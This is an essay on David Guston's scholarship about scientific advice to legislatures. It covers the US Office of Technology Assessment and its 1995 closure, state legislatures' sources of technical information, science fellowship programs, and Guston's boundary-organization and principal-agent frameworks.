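# David H. Guston on technical advice for legislatures and the Office of Technology Assessment

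## The Office of Technology Assessment and why Congress closed it, 1972 to 1995

David H. Guston, a political scientist at Arizona State University, has studied since the 1990s how legislatures get scientific and technical advice and what they do with it. His book *Between politics and science* (2000) concerns the oversight of research. His work on advice deals largely with the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which served the US Congress from the early 1970s until 1995, when Congress stopped funding it. Guston and the political scientist Bruce Bimber wrote a handbook chapter on government and science, "Politics by the Same Means" (1995), and in 1997 they published a special journal issue called "The End of OTA". Guston and Robert Margolis wrote the chapter on OTA's origins, accomplishments and demise in Morgan and Peha's *Science and Technology Advice for Congress* (2004). The book's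 premise is that the closure left Congress with no institutional arrangement for bringing expert advice into its decisions.

### Why Congress wanted its own advice

Technology assessment is the study of a technology's likely effects on society, done to inform people who have to make decisions about it. The term came from a House science subcommittee in 1966. Its chairman, Connecticut Democrat Emilio Daddario, wanted early warning of the harm that new technologies could do, especially to the environment. Some in industry suspected that technology assessment was regulation under another name and called it "technology harassment". Daddario replied that the new office would inform Congress and would not regulate anyone.

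Kunkle (1995), in *New Challenge or the Past Revisited?*, argues instead that the bill passed because members wanted technical advice that did not come from the president. Senator Edward Bartlett had complained in 1963 that committees relied on testimony from the scientists who had conceived a program and would spend the money. In the House debate of 1972, Charles Mosher, an Ohio Republican, said that Congress was "constantly outmanned and outgunned by the expertise of the executive agencies". Others doubted that Congress needed a new body. H.R. Gross of Iowa called it "one more boondoggling board" and suggested giving the work to the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, since renamed the Government Accountability Office.

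The last amendment before the House vote supports Kunkle's reading. Under the original bill, OTA's governing board would have included four presidential appointees and the heads of GAO and the Congressional Research Service (CRS), the part of the Library of Congress that answers questions from members and committees. Jack Brooks, a Texas Democrat, counted these six and the director they would choose as the president's people, so by his count they could outvote Congress 7 to 4. The House accepted his alternative, a board of only representatives and senators, and passed the bill 256 to 118. Democrats favored it 180 to 39, while Republicans split almost evenly, 76 to 79. After a compromise with the Senate, the Technology Assessment Board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party. Outside experts got a separate advisory council. President Nixon signed the act in October 1972,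 and OTA began work in early 1974.

### How OTA made a study

A study began with a request. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Office of Technology Assessment*, the statute allowed requests only from committee chairs (for themselves, for the senior minority member or for a majority of the committee), the Board, and OTA's director in consultation with the Board. Princeton University's *The Assessment Process* preserves OTA's own account of the later steps. Most requests came jointly from a committee's chair and its senior minority member. OTA staff checked whether the agency had the resources and whether interest in the subject was broad and bipartisan. The director then sent a proposal to the Board, which decided whether to go ahead.

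For each major study, OTA assembled an advisory panel of experts and people from the industries, groups and agencies that the subject affected. The panel met two or three times, suggested approaches and criticized drafts. OTA wanted disagreement on these panels and did not try to bring them to a consensus; the agency remained responsible for the conclusions. Its staff did the research and most of the writing, and contractors did particular analyses and case studies. Staff and outside experts then reviewed the full draft, the director approved it, and the Board reviewed it again and authorized its release. The report went to the committees that had asked for it, a summary went to every member of Congress, and the public could read the full report.

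An OTA report set out policy options and the likely consequences of each, but did not recommend one. Some members of Congress disliked this. A leading congressman once complained to the New York Times that Congress needed "clear strategic advice", according to Adam Keiper's history of the agency, *Science and Congress*, in The New Atlantis.

Keiper also describes a study that had a traceable effect. In 1983 a committee asked OTA about the polygraph, or lie detector. OTA reviewed only existing research. It concluded that in criminal investigations the polygraph detected deception better than chance, though with error rates that might be considerable, and that its use in screening personnel had no scientific validity. Five years later Congress passed the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, which strictly limited employers' use of the device. Such direct links were rare. More often OTA helped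 committees frame an issue, and sometimes Congress dropped a bill because of OTA's work, an effect that is hard to see in legislation.

Over its life OTA produced about 750 publications, including background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings as well as full assessments. A full assessment took one to two years and cost around half a million dollars. Congress capped OTA's staff employees at 143 from fiscal 1985 onward, but *On the Edge*, a 1995 article by the American Institute of Physics, put its staff at 190. Contractors may account for much of the difference. The article also put the last full-year budget at $21.97 million, which a later cut reduced to $21.3 million. Estimates of how many outsiders took part each year range from up to 1,500, in a tribute by Representative Amo Houghton, a New York Republican, to nearly 5,000, in OTA's own account.

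### Partisan trouble in the 1970s and the repair

Daddario, who had left Congress, became the agency's first director, and the Board controlled the agency closely. Senator Edward Kennedy, the Board's first chairman, proposed the first study, on generic drugs, to settle a dispute before his own health subcommittee. The Board went ahead without waiting for the advisory council, which was due to meet a month later. According to Kunkle, this treatment of the council led its chairman, Harold Brown, to resign in 1975.

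Board members also placed their own aides on OTA's staff, and in 1977 that practice nearly destroyed the agency. Daddario resigned in May. A week later a Republican member left the Board, saying that Kennedy had turned it into a "one-man operation", and the press reported that Kennedy had pushed Daddario out to install a long-time aide. Kennedy denied trying to monopolize the agency, and Daddario denied that anyone had forced him out. Conservatives who had expected from the start that OTA would serve Kennedy could now cite the episode.

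The next director was Russell Peterson, a former Republican governor of Delaware and a committed environmentalist. He insisted on the power to hire and fire staff, and he ended the placements. According to Peterson's later account in The New Atlantis, one senator threatened to halve the budget in response, and Peterson replied that he would rather have half the budget and a credible organization. He then drew up a list of priorities for OTA with advice from more than 5,000 outsiders. The list included population growth and contraception, which brought him into conflict with Senator Orrin Hatch, a Utah Republican. Peterson resigned in early 1979, after less than a year and a half.

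John Gibbons, a physicist, ran OTA for the next fourteen years. He stopped cost overruns, surveyed committees every year about their needs, and kept the agency to questions Congress had asked. Kunkle gives Gibbons most of the credit for the recovery, while Keiper gives Peterson a larger share for freeing the staff from the Board's patronage. The two accounts are broadly compatible, since Gibbons kept the recovery going by dropping the independent agenda that had got Peterson into trouble, after Peterson had already made the staff independent.

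By 1991, a joint project of the conservative-leaning American Enterprise Institute and the Brookings Institution had reported that members of both parties considered OTA "highly credible". Cato Unbound's *The Political Economy of Expertise* (2019) quotes that judgment and notes that the project attributed it to OTA's efforts to avoid firm stands on policy.

One large exception was the background paper OTA published in April 1984 on the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against ballistic missiles. A physicist under contract wrote it without the usual advisory panel and concluded that the chance of such a defense working as advertised was too remote to serve as a basis for national policy. The Pentagon and the White House objected strongly. A fuller and more balanced report followed in 1985, and a third in 1988 found that the defense could destroy at best a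 modest fraction of incoming Soviet missiles. Kunkle describes the affair as brief and says that OTA largely avoided contentious subjects afterward, which is hard to reconcile with the 1988 report and the uproar over it.

### The vote of 1995

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in four decades, after promising in their Contract with America to cut congressional spending. Senator Connie Mack of Florida, who now chaired the subcommittee on Congress's own budget, announced that he would end OTA's funding. His House counterpart, Ron Packard of California, took the same position. To save the agency's work, Houghton proposed cutting 50 of its 190 jobs and about a third of its budget and moving the rest into CRS. The Senate Appropriations Committee objected that such a merger would "substantially harm" CRS, and the plan failed. Sternberg reported in *Congressional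 Decision To Disband OTA Prompts Dire Warnings From Supporters* that negotiators from the two houses agreed on July 27, 1995, to a budget with no money for OTA's continued operation. The agency closed at the end of September. Congress left the 1972 statute in force, which matters to later attempts to restore the office.

### Rival explanations

The stated aim of closing OTA was to save money, but many of the agency's supporters regarded the saving as a gesture. According to AIP's *Pessimistic Outlook for Office of Technology Assessment* (1995), Senate leaders wanted to cut $200 million from a legislative budget of $2.4 billion. OTA's $22 million was less than one percent of that budget but about 11 percent of the target, so for Mack's subcommittee it was more than a token. But OTA's defenders could point to savings many times its cost, since Congress had saved several hundred million dollars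 after a 1994 OTA study of the Social Security Administration's plan for new computers. The need for cuts also does not explain why Republicans chose OTA. Blair (2013), in *Closing OTA*, notes that the new majority's program singled out by far the smallest of the agencies that served Congress. Closing it let Republicans say that they had sacrificed an entire agency. Robert Filner, a former Democratic congressman quoted in the campaign group CSRL's *Office of Technology Assessment (OTA)*, said that Newt Gingrich, the new Speaker of the House, "had to cut something" and that OTA had little political support.

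Packard and Mack gave duplication as their main reason, saying that GAO and CRS, or the National Academy of Sciences, could do the same work. Gross had made the same charge in 1972, the year OTA was created, and in 1979 a Democratic subcommittee chairman, Jim Sasser, reported hearing it from colleagues. The reply is that the other agencies did different jobs. FAS's *Technology Assessment and Congress* explains that GAO mainly evaluated programs already in operation and CRS supplied information fast. A CRS employee who had also worked at OTA told Keiper that at CRS anything that took two weeks "used to be called a 'major project'". The National Academy usually required its panels to agree on a recommendation, and it worked far more for executive agencies than for Congress.

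The best evidence against duplication comes from the Republican Senate. Its Appropriations Committee rejected the transfer to CRS, writing that the two agencies' purposes, procedures, methods and governance were "quite different". Packard told the House that OTA "has done a good job". He seems to have meant that Congress could manage without a separate agency for this work, which is a judgment about priorities, not overlap.

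Robert Walker, the Pennsylvania Republican who chaired the House Science Committee, complained that OTA's reports came out after Congress had already decided. This criticism has more substance, because a Congress lasts two years and a study that took 18 to 24 months could use up nearly all of one. Roger Herdman, who had succeeded Gibbons in 1993, admitted that reports sometimes lagged behind legislation, as Leary (1995) reported in *Congress's Science Agency Prepares to Close Its Doors*. Herdman added that staff issued interim reports and testified on work in progress. Houghton (1995) wrote in *In Memoriam* that OTA testified more than once a week in its busiest periods. Former staff also argue that OTA worked on slow problems that came back year after year, and its 1975 report on tanker safety was indeed reissued in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez oil spill. Still, the delay cannot have decided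 the matter by itself, because the National Academy, one of the substitutes that the critics proposed, was regularly slower.

Republicans rarely gave bias as their public reason for closing OTA, but Keiper thinks many of them believed the agency was too liberal to keep funding. Keiper interviewed former staff and is sympathetic to conservative doubts about the agency. Republicans remembered Kennedy and the missile defense reports. In 1988 Senator Jesse Helms had called OTA's work on missile defense "pernicious and distorted". Some former employees told Keiper that the staff was 80 to 90 percent Democratic, and one said that mildly pro-government views got into many reports. But the Board, which reviewed major studies before release, was evenly divided between the parties, and some Republicans thought well of the office. The conservative Heritage Foundation's 1984 paper accused OTA staff of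 trying to discredit missile defense, but it also found the agency's quality control as careful as GAO's. Senator Charles Grassley of Iowa defended the office, saying that without an unbiased source Congress would have to rely on organizations with a stake in the programs at issue (quoted in CSRL 2026).

Determining whether the reports were slanted would require comparing them with the evidence they drew on, because the staff's politics and the Board's balance are not enough to settle the question. The suspicion also arose from who could request studies. Democrats controlled the House from OTA's founding until the start of 1995, so every House chair who could request a study was a Democrat until the agency's last months.

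The last explanation is that OTA had too few defenders in Congress when it came under threat. "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one," Gibbons told Leary. Ordinary members could not request a study, a rule the founders intended and one that also protected the staff from overwork. Mosher told the House in 1972 that OTA's studies would be too large for individual requests. As a result, the agency had close ties to committee leaders but hardly any to other members. By Houghton's count, only 31 members of Congress ever sat on the Board. The 1994 election then replaced the chairs and brought in a large class of new members who, in Keiper's account, were practically unaware that OTA existed. In 1995 the House did not formally appoint its half of the Board.

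OTA had few supporters, which explains why a handful of determined opponents could close it, though not why they wanted to. In 1993, when Democrats still held both houses, some conservative members tried to end its funding and failed. Two years later the leadership backed the idea, and only a few members from either party fought it.

### Neutrality as a strategy

Bimber's *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) argues that the structure of an institution shapes the strategies of the experts who work for it. Bimber tests this theory on OTA and compares OTA with the other agencies that serve Congress. OTA answered to both parties and both houses. Taking any side would have offended people who controlled its budget, so it adopted neutrality as a strategy for survival. Political pressure thus made OTA more neutral, contrary to the common view that contact with politics makes experts partisan.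 The history under Gibbons fits the argument well, and the missile defense reports show how a departure from neutrality, or the appearance of one, could hurt the agency.

Bimber also observed that OTA's contribution to policymaking was "not as well formalized or institutionalized as that of its sibling agencies", and Cato Unbound uses this remark to explain why the agency was easy to close in 1995. Kunkle, writing while OTA was still under threat of closure, thought its neutrality had become part of the problem. The more OTA confined itself to supplying information on request, the more it resembled CRS and the harder it was to justify as a separate agency. But the new majority would close it if it claimed a bolder role in technology policy.

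Neutrality alone cannot have led Congress to close OTA, though, because CRS also had a reputation for objectivity and survived. CRS answered questions from any member, about half a million a year by Keiper's figure, while OTA worked for 30 to 60 committees and subcommittees.

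## The study of state legislatures behind "Informed Legislatures", 1993 to 1997

Guston began studying state legislatures while OTA was still open. Between 1993 and 1995 he, Megan Jones and the physicist Lewis Branscomb ran the State Legislature Science and Technology Project, a study of where state lawmakers got technical information and what they thought of it. Jones, Guston and Branscomb (1996) published the results in the book *Informed Legislatures*, about a year after OTA closed. Some references to the book wrongly credit Bruce Bimber, Guston's co-author on other work, and Harvard's archive entry leaves out Jones, the first author.

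Three papers accompanied the book. *Science and technology advice to state legislatures* (1996), a conference paper, summarized the field work. In *The demand for and supply of technical information and analysis in state legislatures* (1997), Guston, Jones and Branscomb treated the legislature as a market for information. In *Technology-Assessment in the US State Legislatures* (1997), the same three examined how much technology assessment the states did themselves. Guston suggested that, with OTA gone, the future of legislative technology assessment in the United States might lie with the states.

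### A market for technical information

The project surveyed all 50 states. In 11 of them the researchers also did field work, including 185 interviews. They asked legislators and staff what technical help they needed, where they got it and what made it useful. They also asked how people used computers, how technical information fared in a political setting, and how satisfied people were with what they had.

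The study used a market model to organize these answers. In the model, legislators and their staff demand technical information. Legislative staff also supply it, as do executive agencies, lobbyists, universities, and organizations that join several branches of government or link government with industry and academia. For example, a staff member who calls a university about groundwater and then writes a memo for a committee both demands and supplies information.

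The model helps to separate two problems. Good analysis may not exist or may never reach the capitol, or it may be available but legislators do not ask for it or do not know how to use it. Guston and colleagues found barriers of both kinds, so they proposed closer ties with a broad range of sources and some education for the "legislative consumer".

The market metaphor fits badly in one respect, because what buyers pay in a market shows how much they want the goods, while legislators get much of their technical information free. The suppliers most eager to give it away are often those with a stake in the vote. Without a price to measure demand, interviews can establish that people would like better information, but not that they would vote to spend money on it.

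### What legislators and staff reported

Demand for technical advice was widespread among both legislators and staff, and it was rising. Supply varied widely in origin and quality. The unexpected result concerned satisfaction.

Political scientists call a legislature professional when its members serve more or less full time, earn a salary they can live on and have staff. In the 1990s study, less professional legislatures relied more on outside sources, which people usually regarded as biased. Yet satisfaction with the available information did not depend on how professional the legislature was.

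The study does not show that outside sources served these legislatures well. A part-time legislator who has never had a research staff may expect little and be content with a lobbyist's fact sheet. Legislators who know what a lobbyist wants may also allow for the bias, and can then still find the information useful. A comparison of only the 11 field states could easily miss a moderate relationship, because a correlation across 11 cases has to reach about 0.6 to be statistically significant by the usual tests.

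*Science and technology advice to state legislatures* reports that three complaints reduced satisfaction everywhere: staff lacked specialized knowledge, there was little forward-looking analysis, and state universities did not provide the information people expected of them. The complaint about universities is the most puzzling, because states fund them and they already employ many of the experts a legislature might need.

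Later interviews in California suggest some reasons. Ashtari, Abbasi and Barnert (2023), in *Perspectives of California Legislators on Institutional Barriers and Facilitators*, interviewed 24 people, 18 of them legislative staff or researchers, about the use of research in health policy. Academics answered more slowly than lobbyists. One interviewee regularly used a University of California group on labor and assumed that other parts of the university could help too, but had no way to find them. Another, who had come to politics from science, said that researchers often had not studied problems as they arise in society.

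The same interviews complicate the link between professionalization and reliance on outside sources. California has one of the most professional legislatures in the country, yet its staff relied heavily on lobbyists. Committee hearings took up 25 to 30 bills at a time. The state had abolished the Assembly Office of Research during an earlier budget squeeze, and one interviewee said the subject experts "were the lobbyists now". A research staff member with a social science degree found lobbyists "really helpful" because staff could not use research they could not digest. Full-time members and a large staff evidently do not prevent this dependence if few of the staff can read a scientific paper.

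According to the publisher's description of *Informed Legislatures*, Jones, Guston and Branscomb accepted that legislatures need partisan analysis but also wanted nonpartisan sources, so that legislators could triangulate among special interests. They favored keeping some of that nonpartisan expertise inside the legislature. Having it inside may not be enough, though. "Just saying you're non-partisan doesn't make you non-partisan," one of the Californians told Ashtari and colleagues, and some distrusted the legislature's own research offices because political leaders controlled them.

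### "Thin" technology assessment

Guston argued that the staff, committees and joint organizations that advised state legislatures were performing a limited form of technology assessment. They answered technical questions for people who had to make decisions. But the project's complaints and recommendations suggest that, compared with OTA, they produced little forward-looking analysis, and so little of the early warning that Daddario had wanted, and involved few people outside the usual circle. They also suggest that the legislatures did not think of the work as technology assessment, so nobody was responsible for doing it well. Guston urged the legislatures to be more "self-conscious" about this role.

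In *Technology Assessment in the USA*, Sadowski and Guston later described the staff who did such work in the states as already stretched and probably not experts. They also quoted the 1997 paper's judgment that the movement behind OTA "had only a modest impact in the states".

Guston looked for models in Europe, where the parliaments of Denmark, Britain and Germany, among others, had technology assessment offices. These probably suited a state better than OTA did because they were much smaller and because the Danish Board of Technology regularly brought lay citizens into its assessments, which fits Guston's advice to expand participation. The states mostly did not follow these models. Nearly two decades later, Sadowski and Guston reported that most had no dedicated organization for technology assessment.

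The project's more practical recommendations were to improve the expertise of legislative staff, give staff and legislators better access to computers and training in their use, and make it easier to reach universities and organizations that link government with other sectors. In *Helping States Tackle Technical Issues*, Branscomb and Guston (1996) argued to a wider audience for better access to expertise and discussed the universities' part in it. Only the better access to computers has plainly come about, and it mattered less than the researchers may have hoped. In a 2019 survey, Missouri legislators said they got their evidence from colleagues, lobbyists and cursory web searches. One of the Californians explained that searching the scientific literature and reading it both take training, which almost nobody on the committee staff had.

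### What the interviews can and cannot show

Amelie Welden recommended *Informed Legislatures* in a review but complained that much of the book simply reported survey and interview responses, "many of them obvious and a little repetitive". The criticism is fair to a point, since anyone who had worked in a statehouse in 1995 knew that staff were generalists and that lobbyists were promoting their own interests.

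However, repetition has some value in interview research. When interviewees repeated the same ideas without adding new ones, Ashtari and colleagues took this as a sign that they had heard the main themes. If people in 11 legislatures have the same complaints, the cause is unlikely to be poor management in one of them. The project also recorded conditions in the 1990s, which later studies can use for comparison.

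The interviews are weaker evidence on other points. They show that people considered outside sources biased, but testing whether the sources were biased would require checking what they supplied against the scientific literature. Interviews also cannot establish whether better information would have changed any law, which would take a comparison of similar bills that legislators handled with and without technical help. In addition, people who work in a legislature have reason to say that it needs more staff.

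The market model suggests that what legislatures pay for is a better test of demand. By that test, demand in the 1990s was weaker than it sounded. Congress had just stopped paying for OTA. California gave up its Assembly research office when money ran short, and Ashtari's interviewees said that nonpartisan research staff had generally suffered more than other staff at such times.

### Missouri's Science Notes

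The best-documented attempt to fill the gap is in Missouri, whose legislature is the kind that worried Guston and his colleagues. Its 197 members meet from January to May, may serve no more than eight years in each chamber, and have an average of 2.2 staff members each. *How Missouri's Legislators Got Their "Science Notes"* (Whitley and Owen, 2022) describes how doctoral students at the University of Missouri, including Owen, went door to door in the capitol in 2018 and 2019 to ask what help lawmakers wanted. The resulting program, the Missouri Science & Technology Policy Initiative (MOST), hired its first five fellows in September 2020.

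The fellows write Science Notes, short surveys of existing research on a legislator's question. The notes set out trade-offs and never recommend a policy. Three people review each note before MOST publishes it. The fellows report to a supervisor at MOST, not to a legislator or committee, because lawmakers said this would make the fellows more credible. Other rules came from the state's ethics commission, which advised that fellows would count as lobbyists unless legislators requested the information and MOST made it public.

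Much of this resembles OTA, especially the refusal to make recommendations. But MOST differs in two ways that are relevant to the complaints against OTA in 1995. Any legislator may ask MOST for a note, whereas OTA worked for committees. MOST also works at the pace of the session. Lawmakers may have only 24 to 48 hours to read a note, so MOST has shortened its notes. In two years it published 194 notes for 85 legislators, about 43 percent of the membership.

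The notes lack the depth of an 18-month OTA assessment. They are short surveys of published research, closer to what the Congressional Research Service produces, and in Guston's terms they are still fairly thin. Their effect is also hard to judge. Whitley and Owen, who both worked for MOST, give figures showing that legislators asked for notes and used them, mostly to prepare testimony and to talk with colleagues. They mention a note on foreign ownership of farmland that informed a bipartisan discussion, but they do not trace any law to a note.

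### Fellowships, AI laws and who pays

Missouri was one of seven states whose legislatures had science fellows by early 2025, according to Adam Jones, Kaye and Fineberg (2025), in *Supplying State Legislatures With Scientific Expertise*. The others were California, Connecticut, Idaho, New Jersey, New York and West Virginia. Fellows usually serve for a year, and over half go on to work for the legislature or a state agency. This partly answers the old complaint about universities, since a fellow brings scientific training into the capitol and knows whom to call. Jones, Kaye and Fineberg say that demand exceeds supply in every state, but they are not neutral on this point, because they are affiliated with the Gordon and Betty Moore Foundation, which pays for many of the programs.

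Some states have tried cheaper arrangements. Members of the Kentucky Academy of Science and a part-time policy specialist study questions that the legislature is considering, such as milk pasteurization and colon cancer screening, as two of the academy's staff explain in *A Culture of Science-Informed Governance* (2025). *The Current Landscape for State Science and Technology Policy Advice*, the National Academies' summary of a meeting in the late 2000s, reports that more than 40 states had such academies, but that many were small, had no permanent staff and took little part in policy.

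Few state legislators have scientific or medical training themselves. The New Jersey State Policy Lab's *Declining STEM Expertise in U.S. State Legislatures* (2025) counted 231 scientists, engineers and health professionals among 7,523 state legislators in March 2025, or 3.07 percent, down from 4.09 percent six months earlier. A fall that steep is doubtful, because the Lab's breakdown by profession lists 193 health professionals but its breakdown by sex includes only 137, and the total of 231 uses the smaller number. With the larger number, the decline would be 7 or 8 percent, not 25. The Lab also found no scientists in West Virginia's legislature, although Roger Hanshaw, the speaker of its lower house, has a doctorate in chemistry. On either count, legislators with such training are few, and most of them come from health care.

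States have nevertheless gone ahead with laws on AI. Craig Jones (2026) wrote that nearly every state with a legislative session in 2026 considered AI bills. He was writing for the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants fewer differences between state laws. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 bills on chatbots alone. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the attorney general to challenge state AI laws that were more than "minimally burdensome". Six months later, Marc Levy of the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) that the order did not seem to have discouraged the states.

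A legislature can act on a technical subject without settling the technical questions itself, as Illinois did with AI. California and New York already required developers of the largest AI models to have protocols against catastrophes such as a biological attack. Illinois lawmakers voted almost unanimously to add a requirement that an independent auditor review whether a developer follows its own policies. The legislature still has to decide whether following those policies is enough, and later whether the audits are any good. To judge either, it needs people who understand the systems.

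Very few state legislators have a background in AI, according to Shields and Eje (2026) in *Report Release*, a summary of research at Rutgers University. They urge states to build up technological knowledge in other offices, including the legislative staff. Jones, Guston and Branscomb made much the same recommendation in 1996. Pennsylvania's first science fellow arrived in 2025 and worked on AI for the bipartisan research commission of the state's 253-member legislature. New York's latest group of fellows has six scientists on two-year appointments, and the Rockefeller Institute of Government (2026) places them across the whole state government.

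These programs may soon grow. Liu (2026) reported in *Pew to fund fellowship, connect researchers with Pennsylvania state legislators* that the Pew Charitable Trusts has given $1.7 million to the Pennsylvania fellowship and, with the Moore Foundation, hopes to help start full-time programs in up to 18 legislatures by 2032. California has put $10 million into an endowment for its own fellowship, but private foundations still pay much of the cost elsewhere. In Missouri they commit money for only one or two years at a time, so the number of questions MOST can answer depends on its grants, not on how many legislators ask.

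## Guston's account of how advice works between science and politics, 1997 to 2015

Legislators ask for technical advice because they do not know the subject, which also makes the advice hard for them to judge, whoever pays for it. Guston began *Between politics and science* with this difficulty. He was writing about research funding, but a legislature that commissions a report faces much the same problem.

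### Relying on people who know more

Guston took his framework from principal-agent theory, which economists use to study contracts and organizations. A principal who needs something done but cannot do it directly delegates the job to an agent. The agent usually knows more about the work and may have different goals. Guston's examples are a patient who relies on a physician and a shopper who relies on a greengrocer.

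Delegation can go wrong at two points. The principal may choose the wrong agent because it lacks the knowledge to tell a good one from a bad one. Later, the agent may cut corners or pursue other interests where the principal cannot see it. Economists call the first problem adverse selection and the second moral hazard, terms that come from insurance. People who expect to fall ill are the most likely to apply for health insurance, and a fire policy gives its holder a reason to commit arson.

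Suppose a state senate committee has $300,000 for a report on whether to fit the state's 80 oldest dams with warning sensors. A university group and an engineering firm that installs such sensors both bid for the work. The firm knows the equipment and writes the more detailed proposal, so the committee picks it. This may be adverse selection, because the firm will profit if the report favors sensors and nobody on the committee can tell whether the extra detail is relevant. The firm then inspects 12 dams instead of the 40 it promised and fills in the rest from old records. This is moral hazard, and the committee may never discover it because the report looks much the same as it would have with all 40 inspections.

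The committee can partly protect itself by making bidders disclose what they sell, withholding part of the fee until outside engineers have checked the work, or paying the university group for a smaller second study. The second study follows an argument by the economist William Niskanen, which Guston reviews, that legislators learn more about what a job should cost when several agencies do similar work. By that argument, some of the duplication that OTA's critics complained about in 1995 was useful because it let Congress check one adviser against another. None of these measures removes the problem, though. The outside engineers also know more than the committee does, and they may share the firm's assumptions.

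Congress faced this problem long before OTA existed. In 1884 it set up a commission to examine four federal scientific agencies whose work seemed to overlap. John Wesley Powell, who ran the Geological Survey, one of the four, testified that research changed as it went along and was therefore "impossible to directly restrict or control" by law. Another scientist complained of congressmen with brains of "not more than two kitten power". Guston agrees with Powell that scientists know things about research that politicians do not, but thinks Powell used this as an excuse for leaving scientists alone.

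The agent also has a problem, because an honest adviser has to convince people who cannot follow the technical work that it was done properly. OTA's outside reviewers and its refusal to recommend a policy make sense as signs of good faith that a member of Congress could recognize without reading the analysis.

### Organizations with two masters

Guston doubted that politicians and scientists could be separated as clearly as the simplest form of principal-agent theory requires. The sociologist Thomas Gieryn had argued that no fixed test separates science from everything else, and that people draw the line in the course of particular disputes, which he called boundary work. When regulators set a safe level for a pollutant, for example, toxicologists can measure the harm at high doses, but deciding how much harm to accept is a political matter. Choosing how to extrapolate from high doses to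 the low ones people encounter is partly scientific and partly political. Sheila Jasanoff, a scholar of science and law, studied the committees that advise US regulators. Guston reports that she found policy was harder to make when people insisted on a clean division between science and politics, and easier when they deliberately blurred it.

Guston (2001), in *Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science*, described the risks of blurring the line between science and politics as the politicization of science and the "scientification" of politics, in which one side copies the other's habits without thinking. Nobody had worked out how much blurring was too much. Guston's answer was the boundary organization, a body that works between science and politics, is accountable to both, and negotiates the line between them as part of its daily work. He first applied the idea to the technology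 transfer office at the National Institutes of Health in *Stabilizing the Boundary between US Politics and Science* (Guston 1999), which combined boundary work with principal-agent theory.

Guston set out three criteria for a boundary organization in his introduction to a December 1999 workshop at Rutgers University, published in *Report of the Workshop on Boundary Organizations in Environmental Policy and Science* (Guston, Clark and colleagues, 2000). Such an organization gives people the opportunity to make "boundary objects", which are things that both science and politics can use. It brings in people from both sides, along with professionals who often mediate between them, and it has a separate line of accountability to each side. A patent, for example, is a boundary object that lets a scientist prove priority in a discovery and gives a politician a measure of what research money is producing.

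Accountability to both sides is the demanding part, and one of the workshop's cases illustrates it. David Cash of Harvard studied the county educators who bring university research to farms on the High Plains, where farmers were drawing down an aquifer. The state's agricultural college employs the educator, but an elected county committee helps set priorities and can recommend that the college hire or fire an educator. The educator therefore answers to the committee for serving the farmers and to the college for giving sound advice.

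### How well OTA fits

Guston had interned at OTA in the summer of 1987. In the workshop report he wrote that a boundary organization stays stable for reasons "akin to" those that scholars had given for OTA's neutrality, an argument traced to Bimber in the first section. According to Guston and colleagues, OTA brought the parties' differences inside the agency, negotiated them for each study, and produced a report that either party could use for its own purposes.

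OTA's 1983 polygraph study may be an example, though Guston did not use it as one. A member of Congress who wanted to stop employers from testing job applicants could cite its finding on screening, while one who wanted the police to keep the device could cite its finding on criminal investigations. Both would be quoting the report accurately. OTA made this easier by listing options without choosing one, since opponents could prefer different options and still argue from the same facts.

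In this account, however, OTA's two principals are the two parties. Guston's theory calls for one principal in politics and another in science, so OTA fits it less closely. The benefits to scientists have to be inferred from the general theory, which holds that a boundary organization shows politicians that researchers are serving the politicians' goals and helps researchers with some of their own. By that reasoning, OTA gave scientists a hearing in Congress and a chance to correct drafts before legislators relied on them. But scientists could not dismiss OTA's director or cut its budget, and the Board had slighted their advisory council from the start. Unlike the county educator, OTA had a single employer, Congress, which was divided by party. It answered to science only in that its staff cared about their professional reputation.

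OTA's closure is also awkward for the theory. Guston and colleagues describe a successful boundary organization as stable against outside forces, but Congress had closed OTA, their example, more than four years earlier. Guston argued that OTA fell mainly as "a sacrifice to the agenda of fiscal discipline", and so had not become politicized. This explanation preserves the claim about neutrality but narrows it, because an organization can satisfy both parties well enough to escape charges of partisanship and still have too little support when they cut the budget. The theory also assumes that both sides of the boundary supply resources, whereas all of OTA's money came from Congress.

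The Health Effects Institute, another of the workshop's cases, had a more stable arrangement. It studies the health effects of air pollution from vehicles, a subject on which the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry did not trust each other's research. Each paid about $3 million toward the institute's budget, which stayed near $6 million for about twenty years.

Guston called the workshop "a plausibility probe" of whether organizations of this kind existed, and said it was not a formal test of whether they helped useful knowledge reach policymakers. The participants had chosen five candidates that looked promising. A test would also need organizations without the two lines of accountability, to see whether their advice did worse.

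### Salience, credibility and legitimacy

The Health Effects Institute had balanced funding, but a 1993 National Academy of Sciences review still found that its research, though of high quality, lacked relevance and timeliness. Robert Walker had much the same complaint about OTA.

Guston and seven co-authors described this sort of failure in general terms in *Knowledge systems for sustainable development* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2003). They concluded that efforts to put science to use are more likely to work when they raise the salience, credibility and legitimacy of information together. Six of his co-authors had defined these terms at length the year before in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002). Information is salient if it is relevant to a choice somebody has to make and arrives in time for it. It is credible if that person finds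 it scientifically plausible and technically adequate. It is legitimate if the process that produced it seems fair and took account of the interests and views of the people affected.

All three are judgments by an audience, so a report can be credible to one party and not to the other. People who cannot check the science judge its credibility by who took part or by whether the organization has been right before. Cash and colleagues also argue that each quality must reach a threshold, and that more of one does not make up for too little of another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that interested its scientists but had little bearing on the decisions of the governments it was meant for, and those governments largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that too few scientists from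 those countries were involved.

Raising all three at once is hard because the obvious ways to raise one can lower another. If the senators helped frame the question about the dams, the report would be more useful to them, but opponents of the sensors might suspect that the senators had steered the result. Keeping the senators away from the engineers would protect the report's credibility, but the engineers might spend a year on a question irrelevant to any bill. Inviting people who live below the dams would make the process fairer. It might also widen the subject from sensors to whether the oldest dams should stand at all, while the committee still had to vote on a bill about sensors. One remedy is to separate the steps. In the US National Assessment of climate change, regional groups first helped set the questions, and a narrower group of experts then did the analysis.

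OTA's procedures involved a similar trade-off, although this too is an application of the framework, not a finding of the papers. Its advisory panels and rounds of review made its reports more credible, and more legitimate to the interests on the panels. But the panels and reviews also took time, and a report that came out after the vote had lost much of its salience.

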